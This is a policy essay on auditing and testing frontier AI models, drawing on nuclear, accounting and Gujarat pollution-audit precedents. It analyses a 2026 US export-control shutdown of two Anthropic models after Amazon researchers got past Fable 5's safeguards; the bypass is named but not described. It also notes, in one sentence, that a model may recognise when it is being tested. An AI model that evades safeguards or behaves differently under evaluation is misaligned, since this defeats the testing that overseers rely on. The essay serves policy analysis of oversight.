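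Nuclear companies also have a financial reason to be strict with one another. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the Price-Anderson Act makes every US reactor operator contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. A similar law would give AI companies a strong reason to police each other. If six developers had to split the cost of a $20 billion accident equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion, even if it had done nothing wrong.

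Neither INPO nor the NRC is infallible. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up for years despite inspections. The NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general found that the cost to the company had influenced the decision.

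Peer inspection would be harder to arrange in AI. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began, most electricity companies served separate areas and lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so each would worry that the other's inspectors might copy its methods.

### Auditing before and after Enron

Before 2002, American accountants wrote the standards for auditing public companies, and the large audit firms reviewed one another. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Weeks later, a rival firm conducting a scheduled review of Andersen's quality controls gave it a clean report. Unlike nuclear operators, the reviewers did not share the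 losses from a failure they missed, and another large firm would eventually review them.

Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. It can fine the audit firms it inspects or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its members and approves its standards. The large firms therefore no longer depend on each other's goodwill for a favorable review.

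Inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found serious faults in 46% of the audits they examined. They choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and under the old system many of these faults might never have been found. Inspectors can also leak information. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff had used stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of that information came from former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG. An AI testing body with secret test questions would risk the same kind of theft whenever a developer hired one of its testers.

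Companies still pay their own auditors, although independent directors now choose them. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no such reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

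### The Gujarat trial

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The auditors were supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state pollution board. They could audit the same factory for no more than three consecutive years, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

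Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
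- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they would draw less attention than a suspiciously good result. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of factories broke the law on particulates, but standard audits cited only 7% of factories for it.

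The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them. More honest audits would have reduced pollution less if the state had been unable to punish anyone.

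Some audit firms were assigned to some factories while being hired directly by others. They reported more truthfully for the factories they were assigned to, so the improvement was not simply a result of honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. For AI, this suggests that critics of METR should worry less about its employees' friendships and more about whether a developer can choose, pay or dismiss its evaluator.

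The trial also casts doubt on some milder remedies. Gujarat already rotated its auditors, and the board could withdraw their certificates, but neither measure had stopped the false reports. This is a reason to expect more from the FRONTIER Act's repeat assessments than from its threat to revoke verifiers' licences.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Random assignment alone might achieve much less, since an auditor chosen by lot could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. The researchers also warn that the result may not hold in other industries or countries.

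In 2015 Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a factory. Factories now pay a fixed price for audits. The same method would reduce the risk of an official assigning friendly evaluators to some AI companies and hostile ones to others. It would work less well if few evaluators were qualified, because a lottery for a specialised biology test might have only one or two entrants.

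### When the public tester is needed

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out which parts of AI testing a government should do itself. The regimes cover passenger aircraft, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, financial products, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

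Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were uncertain and could seriously harm outsiders, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the auditor needed sensitive information. Direct government auditing was also more practical where there were only a few large companies to audit. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices, which are numerous, less dangerous and easy to test in standard ways. Stein and colleagues conclude that a company should choose its own auditor only when people understand the risks well and the test procedure is standardised, neither of which is currently true of frontier AI.

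They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, and say that licensed private auditors under public oversight could examine a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. They estimate that a country with an AI industry the size of America's in 2024 might need hundreds of public staff for this, whereas CAISI has about 30.

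This is useful evidence for dividing the work, but weaker than the Gujarat trial. The study describes who does the auditing without measuring whether the audits prevent harm. It assumes that a regime works best when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, and it measures some of those conditions only roughly, using the number of news results, for example, to estimate public concern. Aviation is among its examples of high public involvement, yet the FAA missed the change to MCAS.

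In several of the industries in the study, including aviation and medicine, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information. They then wrote more standardised guidance, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. People who want companies to lead while the science is young propose roughly the opposite order, with companies developing the methods before officials have learned enough to judge them.

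### Where the comparisons fail

Regulators in older industries had much more time than regulators of frontier AI would have. Boeing took about five years to get the 737 MAX certified, and in 2009 FINRA routinely examined firms every one, two or four years. A frontier developer may release several models in one year. Older industries are therefore a better guide to who should choose the tester than to how often to test or which tasks to include.

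Aviation regulators also have accidents and billions of flights to learn from. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The estimate did not guarantee a good decision, since the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, but investigators could later use it to judge that decision. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model, because there have not yet been any AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

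Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI risk. In Gujarat, a second team could test the same chimney with the same equipment, so the board could pay auditors for accuracy. A second AI evaluator could repeat a hacking test in much the same way, but could not measure whether the first had correctly estimated the chance of a catastrophe. The repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced because factories knew when their regular auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls properly for the day. A surprise visit to an AI developer may catch the company unprepared, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

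## Why the US government used export controls on two AI models

After the 737 MAX crashes, aviation officials could ground the plane under a law written for aircraft. US officials who wanted to stop two AI models in June 2026 had no comparable law, so they used export controls, which normally keep goods and technical information away from foreign buyers. They could have used export controls more gently, so the common explanation that they used a blunt tool because they had no better one is only partly right.

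### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests and a voluntary early-access arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American development, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order stated that nothing in this part of it authorised compulsory licences or approvals for new models.

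Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Like the later versions, they were two forms of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small group of organisations doing defensive security work received it. The next day, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports.

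Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and about a day of hurried talks followed. Accounts of the talks conflict. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", says officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate, according to the privacy association IAPP. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

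At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce did not give details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

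### How access returned

The seriousness of the weakness is still disputed. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

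The government eased the controls in stages:

- On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
- On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Accounts differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

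In August, the White House announced the testing framework that Trump had ordered, but did not publish it. The Atlantic Council had urged the government to use the framework to publish criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a weakness must be and how much notice a company would get.

### Why a hosted model is an awkward export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require American companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The department usually lists these items in public regulations, but it can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking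 equipment to particular buyers in China. In June, Commerce used one to restrict all foreign persons instead of particular buyers.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that although the military-intelligence rule is about certain countries, Commerce restricted people from every country and did not say what military-intelligence use it feared.

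The Commerce Department restricted foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though the code has not left the United States. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Fable 5's users send it a question and receive an answer, but the model itself stays on a server. Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be controlling:

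- The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop hacking software. That would justify a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.
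- Access to the running model is what Commerce seems to have restricted. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them.

The Commerce Department's earlier rules make the access theory harder to defend. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Its best reply is probably that users could distil a model, meaning train a new one on its answers. The Harvard analysis counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is fair, but distillation may be more practical than recovering source code. Anthropic has accused the Chinese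 company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distil its models, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, depends on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers in Canada. Legion argues that no statute gave Commerce this power. It also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance.

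The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving no order for the judge to suspend. Press coverage of the suit seems to have stopped then, and its current status is unclear. A judge might dismiss the case as moot, or hear it because Commerce could send a similar letter at any time. The June controls did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

### What the government lacked

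Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy group, makes the fullest case that the government lacked better tools. He argues that officials had no trusted way to check a claim like Amazon's and no remedy proportionate to what they found. He says the government needs both a credible evaluator, so that its restrictions are justified, and a separate legal power to act on the evaluator's findings, so that it doesn't have to borrow laws meant for something else.

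In June, the government already had testers at CAISI, which was small but had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Hoefer (2026) concludes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that what was missing was a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

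Such a standard would have to define what kind of danger counts. Officials could ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding added little. Or they could ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks both approaches are defensible. Restricting something already widely available is very burdensome and protects few people, but nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Two testers could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether to shut down the model.

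Anthropic has started drafting a severity scale for safeguard weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first version rates a weakness by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can learn the technique. A shared scale would have given officials and Anthropic a more specific basis for their dispute in June. But the companies drafting it sell the models that a high score might restrict, and the scale doesn't set a score that would justify government action.

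The government lacked a suitable legal power partly by its own choice. Ten days before the letter, Trump had said he was not making government approval of new models compulsory. Just Security suggests that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only one-off private directives. The Cato Institute, which opposes drug-style approval for AI, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It considers this worse in some ways than open licensing, because drug regulators have to decide on technical grounds, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

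### Rasser's agency and its graduated remedies

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency that would rely mainly on CAISI for technical work. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, much as the compulsory vetting proposals would. If someone later reported an acute danger, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. Outsiders would check the finding, and the agency would have to give written reasons within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, the courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

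The remedy would depend on the finding:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what people can misuse the model to do | Conditions on release, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
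| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review by several agencies |

Three days should be enough, because the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had. In the Amazon case, it could have run the same requests on several other models in that time. A claim that foreign spies had obtained access would take longer to check, because investigators would have to trace accounts and people.

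The table does not specify who decides which row applies. Anthropic would have put Amazon's finding in the top row, and Sacks would presumably have put it in the bottom one. Rasser's agency would make that decision in writing and a court could review it, which is a large improvement on what happened in June. The agency would still need something like the severity scale to treat similar findings alike.

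The Atlantic Council proposes a simpler division: Commerce could restrict a model only after CAISI made a written finding. Before suspending public access, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the evidence to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The June shutdown lasted less than 30 days, so the time limit would not have shortened it. The requirement to show ongoing harm might have prevented the shutdown, but it could also stop officials from acting on a dangerous weakness before anyone had used it.

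### Why missing tools are only part of the explanation

The letter of 26 June is the best evidence that officials could have acted less bluntly. In it, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce did this under the same export law, with no new agency or statute. On 12 June it could have exempted Anthropic's staff and trusted customers, limited the order to particular countries, or delayed it for a few days. The lack of thresholds and powers explains why officials used a law about foreigners to deal with a software weakness, but not why they gave Anthropic so little notice or restricted everyone at once.

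A narrower order would have had weaknesses, since Chinese companies, for example, can buy access through subsidiaries in Singapore. But the broad order was also a poor match for the danger, because it did not forbid Anthropic to serve American criminals. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

Politics may also have affected the choice. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a separate case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit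 Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June controls, but a different department imposed them, so his reaction doesn't establish that department's motive.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This makes it less likely that officials were worried only about Anthropic. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but if Sacks is right, it had already turned down a request. Whether the government treated the two companies equally therefore depends partly on private talks that the two sides describe differently.

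Amazon's role in raising the alarm is also awkward. It develops competing models, and Rasser calls the episode an example of capture because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set it off. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Its motives would matter less if every such report went through the same independent check.

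Even with better testing, a government might still act before a model has been tested. Suppose that taking a model offline for three days of testing costs $100 million, and that leaving a dangerous weakness open for those three days would do $2 billion of damage on average. Officials would have good reason to take the model offline first if they saw more than a 5% chance that the weakness was dangerous. If the shutdown turned out to be a mistake, a good evaluator could help end it sooner, even where testing could not have prevented it.

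Officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which a model test could not have checked. Hoefer cites a single-source report of this fear, and Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company. If the report is true, the government needed to investigate who was using the model more than it needed a better measure of the model's safeguards.

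### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic's customers lost both models without warning. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "existential". The government justified the order on security grounds, but the order also cut off UK AISI while it was testing the models for safety. CEPA notes that the order hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised that anyone could download it and run it anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat this and similar announcements in Brazil and Japan as responses to the shutdown. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai could not have developed a frontier model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter,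 a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Much of that rise must have come from price and quality, because the controls lasted less than three weeks. A lasting loss of trust is plausible, and would show up in the contracts customers sign over the next few years.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. They cite estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. The warning overstates the effect, since many of those people are probably citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. But losing even a few specialists who understand the safeguards could delay a fix.

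Export rules were already hindering safety tests before June. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how a company that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons may produce controlled information. Showing the results to a foreign expert, even in the same office, can count as an export. A licence can take a month or more, while companies often try to finish testing within weeks, so they may use only American testers or test less.

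How hard it is to share controlled information with a foreign expert depends on the information and the expert's nationality. Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies need no licence to share some biological information with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military information are much stricter, even for Britons and Canadians. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers, with background checks and records that officials can inspect. They also see a benefit in export law, because a developer that might be liable for giving controlled information to foreigners has a reason to find out whether its model would do so.

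### Training compute as another blunt tool

Legislators often use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models need scrutiny. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Unlike the June letter, these limits are public, apply to every developer and let companies plan before training.

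The computation used to train a model is only a proxy for its ability. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high.

This probably does not free Anthropic from all the American rules. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, one model above the limit, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has done so. But some duties apply to each model separately. A developer must publish a report for each new frontier model, so it might not have to publish one for a model below the limit, however well that model could hack. It might also not have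 to report losing control of such a model. A new company that built an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and had never trained a larger one, would have no duties under the compute test.

California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run, so a model might exceed the state's limit even if its original training run did not. The EU's lower limit also covers models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

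Any fixed limit will become less accurate as training improves. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. A model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need 2 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below even the European limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not lower the limit in response.

The NSA's classified tests avoid this problem by measuring hacking ability directly, but developers cannot plan around a threshold they cannot see. A better arrangement would use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models get a quick test, and the results to decide which need closer study. Officials could also add a model below the threshold, as the EU's AI Office already can, but they would have to give written reasons. A low threshold would catch some harmless models, but their developers would face only a short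 test, whereas Commerce's letter led Anthropic to shut off a service for hundreds of millions of people.

### Chips and China's draft controls

Export controls suit chips better than hosted models because a chip has to physically cross a border. Even so, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to give the United States a lasting lead, and that China's AI companies narrowed the gap by building cheaper, open models. This is a reason not to expect too much from the controls, but it doesn't show how far those companies would have got with all the chips they wanted.

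China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing restricted models on computers overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of remote use that the US Commerce Department had restricted in June.
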